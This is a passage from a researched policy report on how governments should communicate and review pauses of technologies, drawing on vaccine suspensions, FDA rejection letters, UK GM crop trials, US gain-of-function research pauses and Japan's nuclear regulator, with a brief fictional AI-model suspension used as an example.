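Good reasons and clear conditions help little if people hear about a pause late or from someone other than the government. Californians learned of the order against Waymo six days after it took effect, and in June 2026 the reasons for the order against Anthropic reached the public largely through the company and the press. US health agencies did better in April 2021, when they paused the Johnson & Johnson (J&J) vaccine against COVID-19. A month earlier, many European governments had paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, although the European regulator advised that vaccination could continue. Researchers have measured how both pauses affected people's willingness to get vaccinated, which provides unusually direct evidence of how the public responds to such news.

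### The order of work

At 7 am on Tuesday 13 April 2021, the CDC emailed journalists a short joint statement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. CDC and FDA (2021) reported six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among people who had received the J&J vaccine, out of more than 6.8 million doses. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. The agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine "out of an abundance of caution" while they investigated.

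The statement is a good model for what an agency should do, and in what order:

1. Notify the people who must act. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous in these cases, so they needed to know at once.
2. Publish the decision and a short summary of the evidence together. Anyone who read that the agencies had paused the vaccine could see in the same text how rare the clots were.
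3. Name one person who will answer for the decision. The statement named two, Anne Schuchat of the CDC and Peter Marks of the FDA, but both stood behind the same words.
4. Say what is unknown. The agencies said that they still had to work out what the six cases meant. They could also have warned that the count would probably rise once doctors knew what to look for.
5. Give the date of the next update. The agencies promised a press briefing that day and a meeting of the CDC's outside vaccine advisers the next.

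A government can avoid most timing problems by telling the public and the people who must act on the pause within the same hour. If hospitals hear a day before the public, the news may leak without its explanation. If the public hears first, doctors face frightened patients before they know what to tell them. For an AI model, the people who must act include any hospital or bank that has built the model into its own systems.

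Foreign governments may also need notice of a pause. The CDC and FDA statement also went out as a letter to international colleagues. South Africa, which was giving the J&J vaccine to its front-line health workers, paused when the United States did. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* points out that South Africa had no other vaccine to use and lost two weeks as a large wave of infections was starting. Pausing was less risky for the United States, which had two other vaccines to offer.

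### Ten days to a decision

The CDC's advisers met in public on 14 April. They reached no decision and arranged to meet again on 23 April, according to an update in POZ's *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*. CIDRAP's *ACIP opts to lift pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine* reports that at the second meeting they voted 10 to 4 to bring the vaccine back, with one member abstaining because of a conflict of interest. The agencies lifted the pause the same day.

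By then the agencies had confirmed 15 reported cases, all in women aged 18 to 59. The FDA announcement gave this figure alongside the original six, so readers could see that the known risk had grown during the pause. The FDA judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for everyone aged 18 and over, so the agencies didn't restrict it to men or older women. They added a warning about the clots to the fact sheets for vaccinators and patients.

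Those warnings did not reach everyone. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, mention a follow-up survey of 1,845 people who had the J&J vaccine after the pause, in which 17.5 per cent said they had received no information about the risk. Some may have forgotten, but an agency that relies on a warning when it lifts a pause should check that people are getting it.

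### Divided advice in Europe

Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses vaccines for the EU, advised that vaccination could continue during the investigation. According to EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), nothing yet indicated that the vaccine had caused the clots, which were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. Most EU governments still stopped using it, and *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) lists seventeen EU countries that had done so by 16 March.

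The EMA's comparison was about clots in general, but the danger turned out to be a few rare kinds that occur with low levels of blood platelets. On 18 March the EMA said that a link between the vaccine and these clots was possible but not proven, and that the benefits still outweighed the risks. The Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reports 25 such cases among about 20 million vaccinated people. Most countries resumed vaccination the following week. By early April the agency had reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people, according to EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). It again concluded that the benefits were greater, but a dozen countries now restricted the vaccine for younger people, and Denmark stopped using it.

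The EMA was judging whether the vaccine should stay on the market, while each government had to decide whether to use it. Anyone following the news could reasonably have thought that the experts contradicted each other. The Danish Medicines Agency reported the EMA's view that a decision to resume would depend partly on each country's infection rate and vaccine supply. A country in the middle of a deadly wave with few other vaccines should accept a risk that a country with fewer infections and more vaccines can refuse.

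Denmark explained its decision on the AstraZeneca vaccine fairly well. In *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, the Danish Health Authority agreed with the EMA's general findings and gave its reasons for deciding differently. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *LTT regarding the use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in Denmark* (2021) adds that the epidemic was fairly stable and that most people at risk had already had a vaccine or were due to get one. Officials also kept to their timetable. On 25 March they extended the pause by three weeks, as the Danish Health Authority's *The decision to put vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021) announced. They decided on 14 April, just before the extension ran out.

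The governments that paused for a week and then resumed were in a more awkward position, because they had set aside the EMA's advice on 11 March and then relied on it on 18 March. They could defend this only by explaining that the EMA had examined the rare clots in between. AIFA (2021), the Italian medicines agency, at least told people to expect the next European recommendation between 6 and 9 April.

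### What the AstraZeneca pauses did

Survey results differ on whether the suspensions put people off vaccination. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, found a sharp drop in willingness. Agosti and colleagues also found an effect, as did Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. A Danish panel survey, *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), found no effect. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, used dose counts rather than survey responses.

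| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | About 500 people in each of eight countries: answers on 10 March against the following six days | Acceptance fell by 8 points overall, by 11 points in countries that suspended the vaccine, and by a non-significant 1 point elsewhere |
| Agosti and colleagues | 35,390 people in 28 countries: countries that suspended the vaccine against those that didn't | Hesitancy rose by about 7 points more in the suspending countries |
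| Carrieri and colleagues | More than 35,000 people in the EU, week by week | Hesitancy rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly faded |
| Danish panel | 1,491 Danes who answered in February and again in late March | 89 per cent were willing both times |
| Jain and Lorgelly | Vaccinations in 19 countries that paused and 9 that didn't | 0.5 points fewer people with a first dose and 1.5 points fewer with both, neither significant |

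Timing explains part of the disagreement. Petersen and colleagues show that acceptance rose until 10 March in most of the countries they studied. If acceptance rose after February and then fell back in March, the Danish panel would have missed both changes. The panel also asked a yes-or-no question, while Petersen's team let people say how strongly they agreed. Another Danish survey collected daily data with a yes-or-no question and also found no drop, so many Danes may have become less sure without changing their answer.

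Petersen's estimate also has a weakness, because the "before" figure comes from a single day. With about 500 interviews per country spread evenly over a week, only roughly 70 people in each country were interviewed that day. The drop looks too large to be pure chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Jain and Lorgelly's result is reassuring but less precise than it sounds. Their figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way for first doses, so they can't rule out a moderate fall. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so when one person turned down a dose, someone further back in the queue could take it and the national total would hardly change. They also left out Denmark and Norway, which never ended their pauses, so their result applies only to short pauses.

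The suspensions probably caused a brief dip in willingness to get vaccinated, but there is no clear sign that fewer people did. Carrieri and colleagues found that hesitancy rose by 8 points more among people with low trust in science than among those with high trust, who barely reacted. AstraZeneca's reputation may have suffered more. After the suspension, Danes rated the safety of its vaccine at 5.4 out of 10, against 8.3 for Pfizer's, but there are no ratings from before the suspension to compare these with.

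### What the Johnson & Johnson pause did

Most American surveys found that the pause had little effect on vaccine hesitancy. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a Census Bureau survey that ran every two weeks until 26 April. The trend in the share of hesitant adults didn't change significantly, though people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* also found no rise in hesitancy. Its researchers went back to 1,143 unvaccinated people they had interviewed before the pause. These people had become slightly keener on vaccination, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021).

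In web surveys by Salmon and colleagues, the hesitant share of all participants stayed close to constant, at about 42 per cent before the pause, 43 per cent during it and 40 per cent afterwards. These figures come from multiplying the hesitant share of unvaccinated people by the unvaccinated share of participants. Hesitancy seems to change more when only unvaccinated people are counted. Their hesitant share was growing by 0.7 points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off. That share would rise even if nobody changed their mind, because keen people were steadily getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

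Kohler's undergraduate thesis at Stanford, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), reached a very different conclusion. Kohler modelled how vaccination would have spread without the pause and compared the forecast with the doses Americans received. Kohler estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week, which left 11 million fewer people vaccinated by mid-June and may have led to as many as 500 extra deaths from COVID-19.

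The surveys alone can't rule out Kohler's estimate, because at 1.2 million doses a week, the loss by 26 April would have been only about 1 per cent of American adults, too few for most surveys to detect. The better objection is that vaccination was slowing anyway. PolitiFact's *Did Johnson & Johnson pause harm vaccine confidence?* notes that the slowdown came as more and more of the people still unvaccinated didn't want a vaccine. If Kohler's model overestimated how long demand would have lasted without the pause, it also overestimated the pause's effect. The true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a serious loss, but 11 million is probably too high.

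Salmon and colleagues also asked about trust in the vaccine safety system. After reading a short description of the pause, 34 per cent of people said that it raised their trust and 40 per cent said that it made no difference, which leaves about a quarter who trusted the system less. Opinions split according to what people already thought of the CDC:

| Effect of the pause on trust in the safety system | People who trusted the CDC | People who didn't |
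|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 47% | 19% |
| Lowered it | 13% | 52% |

The Irish experiment on pandemic information found a similar split. A well-run announcement can reassure people who already trust an agency, but it may confirm the suspicions of those who don't.

### Who should give the reasons

When officials stop a company's product, the company knows why and usually has a press office ready to explain, but it also has an interest in making the reasons sound minor. American drug rejections show how much the company's explanation can leave out. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the faults in the application and may recommend how to fix them. For years the agency generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so the public had to rely on the company's account.

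Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA checked those accounts in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They took 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 and compared each one, statement by statement, with any press release the company issued about it. The press releases matched only 14 per cent of the FDA's statements, the main result reported in The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015). Companies issued no press release for 18 per cent of the letters. For another 21 per cent, the press release contained nothing that matched the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

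The 14 per cent figure needs some care, because press releases are short and nobody expects them to repeat every complaint about a factory or a label. But Lurie told The Rheumatologist that companies also left out most findings that linked a drug to a higher death rate, and brevity doesn't excuse that. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) later studied letters in which the FDA refused even to consider an application, in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Companies disclosed 16 of the 103 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

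In RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, Lurie says companies could publish their complete response letters or write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself. The FDA took the last option ten years later, in July 2025, when it put more than 200 letters in a public database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, points out that all of them concerned products the FDA had since approved and that most were already public. The FDA went further that September, when it released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly.

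In *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warns drug companies that, now that the letters are published, investors and regulators can compare a company's statements with its letter and sue over the differences. Outsiders can also repeat Lurie's comparison, which matters because Lurie's team worked for the FDA and used the agency's own letters as the standard.

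When an agency orders a pause, it should publish the reasons itself, either when it tells the company or very soon after. The company should be able to reply in the same place, because agencies make mistakes and, like companies, have reputations to protect.

### Reversals, corrections and leaks

The FDA then communicated a reversal poorly. In April 2026 it stopped publishing the letters after an unnamed drug company filed a formal petition against the practice. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* reports that officials confirmed the pause only in July. Days later, on 10 July, the agency posted 14 new letters, the oldest from 23 April. In the meantime, an investor who found no letter for a drug in the database could have concluded that the drug had not been rejected.

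On the day the letters reappeared, Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) noted that the FDA had not posted an answer to the petition, though it had until October to do so. IntuitionLabs' *FDA complete response letters dataset* (2026) counts 458 letters in the database by mid-August and reports that the agency aimed to propose a formal rule in October. A rule would make it harder for the agency to stop publishing the letters again without saying so. Craven's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (2026) reports that outside experts were also asking for improvements by then.

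Agencies should announce a reversal as prominently as they announced the original decision. They should say who made the reversal and whether the facts changed, officials' view of acceptable risk changed, or the first decision was a mistake. Agencies tend to avoid admitting a mistake, but people who lost money or went without a product have a right to know.

Governments should issue a correction notice when an error affects how people judge the risk, such as a wrong number of cases. The correction should appear at the top of the original statement, keep the old figure visible, and go to everyone who received the first version. Minor errors don't need a notice. For example, the CDC and FDA e-mail about the J&J vaccine gave the day as Friday when it was Tuesday.

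When a document leaks, it is usually better for the agency to confirm whether the document is genuine, say what it leaves out, and publish as much of it as is safe. Officials may be tempted to brief reporters anonymously instead, as they did after Commerce's letter to Anthropic reached the press. If the agency confirms only the leaks that flatter it, people will soon take its silence about other leaks as a sign that they are genuine.

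The fictional agency that suspended Heron 3 could handle the three situations like this:

| Situation | What the agency could publish |
|---|---|
| Its test result was wrong | On 4 March we said that Heron 3 gave usable help in 62 of 200 attempts. The correct figure is 52, because our testers had counted ten refusals as help. The suspension stands, since no rival model gave usable help more than three times. |
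| A newspaper prints a milder draft | The draft is genuine. Our staff wrote it on 28 February, before they had tested Heron 3 themselves, and it called the danger moderate. We are publishing the final assessment today, without the prompts, so that readers can compare the two. |
| The suspension was a mistake | We are restoring access to Heron 3 today. Its safeguards have not changed. The help it gave was already in public manuals, which we should have checked before 4 March. Larkfield told us this at its hearing, and it was right. |

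### Signs of trouble

Outsiders can often spot a failing announcement before they can judge the evidence. One sign is that officials contradict each other. This may be harmless if they are answering different questions, as the EMA and the Danish authorities were. In that case, they should say so in the same statement.

If a promised update never comes, people can't tell whether the agency found something alarming, found nothing, or lost interest. An agency with no news should still publish a line on the promised day saying so and giving the next date. When the American vaccine advisers failed to decide on 14 April, they named a new date and kept it.

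Shifting reasons for a pause are also a bad sign, as in June 2026, when they moved from foreign military intelligence to a flaw in the safeguards. New evidence can justify a change, but the agency should date the new reason and say whether the old one still holds. Otherwise a company may spend weeks fixing a problem that no longer matters.

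## Running the review in the open

A government that pauses a technology still has to find out how dangerous it is, and public trust in the findings depends partly on who did the research and how. Britain, the United States and Japan each ran long reviews largely in public. British scientists counted weeds and insects in fields of genetically modified (GM) crops, an American advisory board debated dangerous virus research in open meetings, and Japan's nuclear regulator has livestreamed its meetings since 2012. Outsiders and dissenters improved the record in all three countries, but there is little sign that openness won over people who already distrusted the government.

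### Choices to make before the evidence comes in

A reasonable arrangement is for the government to pay for the research, an outside team to do the measuring, and a separate committee to approve the plan and check the work. The company knows its product best, but it stands to gain from a particular result, and the officials who ordered the pause have a decision to defend. An outside institute has less at stake, though it needs time to learn about the product.

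The agency should publish the plan before anyone has results. It should specify what the researchers will measure, how often, and how big a difference would matter. Otherwise, they can measure dozens of things and report only the few that came out as they hoped. The plan should also specify who will receive the results, in what order, and who will then decide.

Advisers who understand a technology have often worked for the industry or taken grants in the field. Excluding them all would leave few people who know the subject, so an agency usually does better to publish each adviser's employers, grants and investments, and to record in the minutes who sat out which vote.

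Members of the public can change the review's questions if officials consult them early, but later they can affect only the decision. Open meetings and written comments attract the people who care most, so they are useful for collecting arguments, but an agency needs a survey of a representative sample to measure public opinion reliably.

Finally, advisers will disagree. A useful record names the dissenter, gives their reason and includes the majority's reply. In the fictional Heron 3 case, the record might also promise test results that let readers check whether the dissenter was right: "Dr Osei voted against restoring access because we tested the new safeguards only in English. The other four members thought this gap was too small to justify a longer suspension. We will publish results in six more languages by 30 June."

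### The British farm-scale trials

In the late 1990s several GM crops were close to commercial planting in Britain. They tolerated a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill nearly everything except the crop. Conservationists worried that this would harm farmland insects and birds, which feed on weeds and their seeds. In 1998 the government announced farm-scale trials, which the Organic Research Centre describes as lasting four years, with the first as a pilot. The companies agreed in 1999 not to plant the crops commercially until the trials were over. This halt was voluntary, but everyone knew that it existed and what would end it. The EU halted new approvals at about the same time, but it was not clear to everyone that a halt existed or what would end it.

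*On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (2003) describes how researchers tested beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape at 60 to 70 sites per crop. At each site, the farmer split a field and sowed the GM variety on one half and a conventional variety on the other. Both halves had the same weather, much the same soil and the same farmer, so a difference that recurred across 60 fields almost certainly came from the crop and the way the farmer sprayed it. The researchers started some sites in each of three years, beginning in 2000, so that one unusual summer wouldn't skew the results.

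The government paid for the trials, research institutes did the fieldwork, and an independent scientific steering committee oversaw them. Officials also published the locations of the sites. This let neighbours object before planting, but protesters also used the information to find the sites and destroy some of the crops.

The researchers finished their main field measurements around September 2002. According to SCRI, a Scottish crop institute that took part, the steering committee reviewed the papers and the team sent them to a Royal Society journal for peer review early in 2003. That August, before anyone outside had seen the results, the steering committee published its plan for releasing them. FarmingUK's *Farm scale evaluation of GM Crops* reports that the plan also covered what the government's advisory committee on releasing GM organisms would do afterwards. Ministers would decide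 last, so readers could examine the evidence before the government committed to a decision.

The journal published the results for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003. Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* reports that fields of GM beet and rape had less wildlife in and around them than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) concluded that the trials had failed to show whether the technology was better or worse for the environment. That seems unfair, because the trials produced a fairly clear result for each crop. The results differed between crops, so they couldn't support the single verdict on GM crops in general that both sides wanted.

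Publication exposed a weakness in the maize result. Dickson, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, explains that GM maize looked good mainly because farmers were spraying conventional maize with atrazine, an especially harsh weedkiller. European rules were about to take atrazine off the market, so the comparison would soon be out of date. The trial scientists reanalysed their data and reported in March 2004 that the loss of atrazine would probably shrink the advantage of GM maize but not eliminate it. This error-checking happened before the final decision, and the Swedish experiments on openness weren't designed to measure checking of this kind.

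The trials also tested only how spraying affected wildlife, not whether GM food was safe to eat. Greenpeace's *UK research confirms that GM crops will harm the environment* (2003) called the trials "a political fudge" but cited their results on beet and rape as proof of the group's warnings. The Organic Research Centre had predicted, mostly correctly, that the results were more likely to inflame the dispute than to clarify it.

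### "GM Nation?"

While the scientists were writing up, the government also asked the public for its views. *The origins of the debate*, from a book about the exercise, links the debate to concern within government about regaining trust lost after scandals such as "mad cow" disease. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes its official aim, which was partly to tell the government about the range of people's views, "particularly at the grass roots level". Ministers funded the debate and appointed an independent board to run it. According to the campaign group GMWatch, regional events ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics.

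Just Food reports that 86 per cent of participants did not want to eat GM food and 2 per cent would happily eat it. Most participants wanted a delay for more tests rather than a permanent ban. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the board's finding of "widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies". Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided and would ignore the results.

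A survey by the polling company MORI just after the debate found less opposition. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent of the British public opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The questions differed, and someone can refuse to eat a food without opposing its sale, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), independent researchers who had watched the planning from the inside concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling. The survey was still little comfort to ministers, because 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health.

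Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops* reports that people in the debate also grew more sceptical as they learned more. This should discourage anyone who sees consultation as a way to persuade the public. But it doesn't show that the participants were wrong, since learning about a real gap in the evidence should make people more cautious.

The worst flaw was probably that the debate ended in July, three months before the trial results came out. Thousands of people discussed whether to grow GM crops without having seen the best evidence on the question, even though the government had paid for that evidence and knew it was nearly ready.

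### The 2004 decision

When the board reported in September 2003, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, promised to "reflect carefully" on its findings and weigh them alongside the scientific and economic reviews, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*. The government's advisory committee gave its advice on the trial results in January 2004. On 9 March, Beckett told Parliament that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and rape as farmers had managed them in the trials, but would allow the GM maize under conditions, including further research on what would happen once atrazine was no longer used.

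At the end of that month Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up, saying the conditions would make it not worth selling. After more than five years, the trials had cleared one crop, and no British farmer ever grew it commercially.

The government clearly took the science into account, since its decision followed the trial results crop by crop. But participants in the debate had asked for delay, and ministers still approved maize, though with strict conditions. The participants got the outcome they wanted because a company made a commercial judgement, so that outcome is very unlikely to have persuaded them that the government listens to the public.

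### The American pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. Scientists call this gain-of-function research. Two flu studies had caused alarm in 2012, and in the summer of 2014 government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

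The U.S. Government's (2014) announcement was a good one. It defined which experiments had to stop, exempted most testing of natural viruses, and allowed exceptions for urgent work. It also said that the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, after an outside panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), drafted recommendations and participants at a National Academies conference discussed them. Officials expected the advice to take six months and the policy three.

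The board did much of its work in public. NSABB (2015) records five public meetings between October 2014 and January 2016. In May 2015, before the contractor had produced its results, the board published a framework for assessing the risks and benefits. NSABB (2016) names the contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and the ethicist Michael Selgelid, who wrote a separate analysis of the moral questions. For the May 2016 meeting, NIH posted a webcast, the draft report and the written comments submitted (NIH, 2016).

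The arrangement had two weaknesses. First, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research under review, also commissioned the risk assessment and supervised the contractor. The board's published framework limited how far NIH could steer the result, but a body that funded none of the research would have been a better choice. Second, although anyone could comment, the announcement focused mainly on engaging "the life sciences community". Scientists who do this work know most about it, but people living near a laboratory, or anywhere a pandemic might reach, also bear the risk.

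The risk assessment was 1,000 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The board concluded that only a small subset of the research was risky enough to need extra review. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a six-page framework with eight criteria for such reviews. The same day, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause.

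A process planned for less than a year had taken 38 months. The public meetings account for only half of that time. The board took about 19 months instead of six to deliver its advice, and the government then took about 19 months instead of three to turn it into policy. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later wrote that every step of the deliberative process had been open to the public (NIH (2019)). That description fits the board's work better than the officials' drafting of the rules.

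CIDRAP also reported criticism of the result. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out a flaw in the criterion that no safer method could answer the same question. Any proposal can meet it if researchers define their question so narrowly that only the dangerous experiment can answer it. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to see the new reviews working before the pause ended and suggested that agencies publish their experience of using them.

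### The closed panel that followed

The process stopped being open once the new reviews went to a panel inside HHS. The panel approved two bird flu projects that the pause had covered. In February 2019 Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in the *Washington Post* that the government had confirmed the funding only after a reporter uncovered it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*. Collins replied a week later that closed review protects confidential proposals and lets reviewers criticise them frankly, and that NIH lists every project after funding it.

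This is a fair defence of keeping unfunded proposals private, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't know who was on the panel or how it reasoned. Federal law may be part of the explanation. It generally requires advisory committees to meet in public, as the NSABB does, but exempts those made up entirely of government employees, and this panel was made up of HHS officials.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the panel in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). By September 2022 the panel had reviewed only three proposals, all from one NIH institute. This could be because few projects are dangerous enough to refer, or because the referral rule was unclear. The rule covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen, but did not define that phrase. One expert told the auditors that some people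 would read the phrase as more likely than not, and others as certain.

HHS did not publish the members' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. The auditors found that this secrecy hampered even their attempt to judge whether the panel had the right expertise. Officials said staff had received threats because of their supposed involvement in this research, which is a serious reason for caution. But the auditors weren't asking for names, and HHS could have said how many virologists, safety specialists and ethicists took part, and described how they weigh a laboratory's safety record, without identifying anyone.

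According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations and still hadn't carried them out by December 2025. The department had improved a little, in that a government website now described four projects that had gone to the panel. Three went ahead with changes and one received no funding. HHS agencies were also sending the White House details of risky projects and the precautions they had taken, but did not publish them. FDA officials told the auditors that they didn't share such information because nobody required them to.

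### The second American pause

A broader policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September, and Reason (2025) reported later that month that no policy had appeared.

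*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research on biological agents where the result could seriously harm society. Researchers whose work might fall into one of these categories must go through a new independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. The body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, which is more than the old panel had to do. However, the agencies that fund the research will set up the review body, even though it is supposed to be independent of them.

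The pause continues under the new policy until the review system exists and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated.

A health department web page, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy sets a single clear standard and will restore public trust. But Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", and the immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally (Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology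 told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities instead of prohibiting research that helps prevent and treat illness.

The first pause covered three named groups of viruses, and its advisers spent 19 months debating in public which experiments were dangerous. The second covers any biological agent, and the order behind it set up no comparable public process. If half the suspended projects do concern a treatable disease, someone would probably have raised that problem early in an open advisory meeting.

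### Japan's nuclear regulator

When the Fukushima nuclear plant failed in March 2011, Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry concluded the next year that the industry had in effect captured its regulators. By May 2012 every reactor in the country was idle, though no single order had closed them. Most had shut down for routine inspections and then couldn't get approval to restart.

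Japan's government created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The authority issued new safety standards in July 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. Its five commissioners hold public, livestreamed meetings, and it publishes their papers and summaries of its staff's meetings with power companies. As a result, a company's case for restarting a reactor and the regulator's objections are mostly on the record.

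The new body has had lapses. In early 2013 a senior official lost his post for giving a power company a draft report on a geological fault before publication. In 2022 it emerged that staff had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the industry ministry, although the reform was supposed to end that relationship.

The February 2023 vote on those lifetimes is a good example of recorded dissent. The commissioners approved the change by four to one in an open meeting. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, saying that no new scientific finding justified it and that it didn't make reactors safer. The public therefore knows what the commissioners disagreed about.

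Two recent cases show how far open meetings can protect a review against false data. The owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor applied to restart it in 2015. In 2020 the regulator discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its submission, which were evidence in a dispute about whether an active fault might run under the reactor. In November 2024 the regulator refused the restart, its first refusal under the new standards. In January 2026 Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, admitted that it might have understated the earthquakes the plant had to withstand. It had told the regulator that it simulated sets of 20 earthquake waves and used the wave closest to the average, but its staff had apparently picked the waves they preferred. The regulator halted its review of the plant.

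A tip-off revealed the Hamaoka problem. Years of public meetings hadn't, because everyone in them was discussing numbers the company had supplied. Livestreams let people watch how a regulator reasons about evidence, but somebody still has to check where the evidence came from. Giving an inspector the right to see the raw calculations, or protecting employees who report fraud, would do more to address this than livestreaming more meetings.

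Polls since the accident give only indirect evidence about trust. In February 2023 a poll by the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper found 51 per cent of people in favour of restarting reactors and 42 per cent against, its first majority in favour since 2011. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and people can support restarts to get cheaper electricity without trusting the regulator more.

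### Comparing the three reviews

| | British crop trials | US virus research, 2014–17 | Japanese reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was open | Trial sites, methods, journal papers and a national debate | Advisory meetings, the risk assessment and public comments | Commissioners' meetings, papers and votes |
| What stayed closed or went unasked | Whether GM food was safe to eat | Policy drafting, then the review panel | Companies' raw data, and some staff contacts |
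| Time taken | More than five years from announcement to decision | 38 months, against a plan of under a year | Over four years from the accident to the first restart under the new rules; nine years to refuse Tsuruga 2 |
| What happened to trust | Many participants thought ministers had already decided | Leading critics accused the government of secrecy 14 months after the pause ended | Support for restarts recovered slowly; trust in the regulator is harder to judge |

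None of these cases can show how openness affected trust, because each country ran its review only once and much else was changing. The British government started its debate because trust was already low, so the mistrust recorded during the debate may have had little to do with the debate itself. Factors other than openness also lengthened the reviews. The British scientists would have needed several growing seasons even in a closed review, and the Tsuruga review lasted so long partly because the company had altered its records.

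The cases give better evidence about how openness affects the quality of decisions. British ministers learned of the atrazine problem through publication before they decided, and Lipsitch could point out the loophole in the American criteria because HHS had published them. The closed panel that applied those criteria had no such outside scrutiny to help it, and government auditors couldn't tell whether it was competent. Its secrecy also lost some of the trust that the open phase had earned, since the people who complained in 2019 were among those who had followed the public process most closely.

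### Is consultation worth the trouble?

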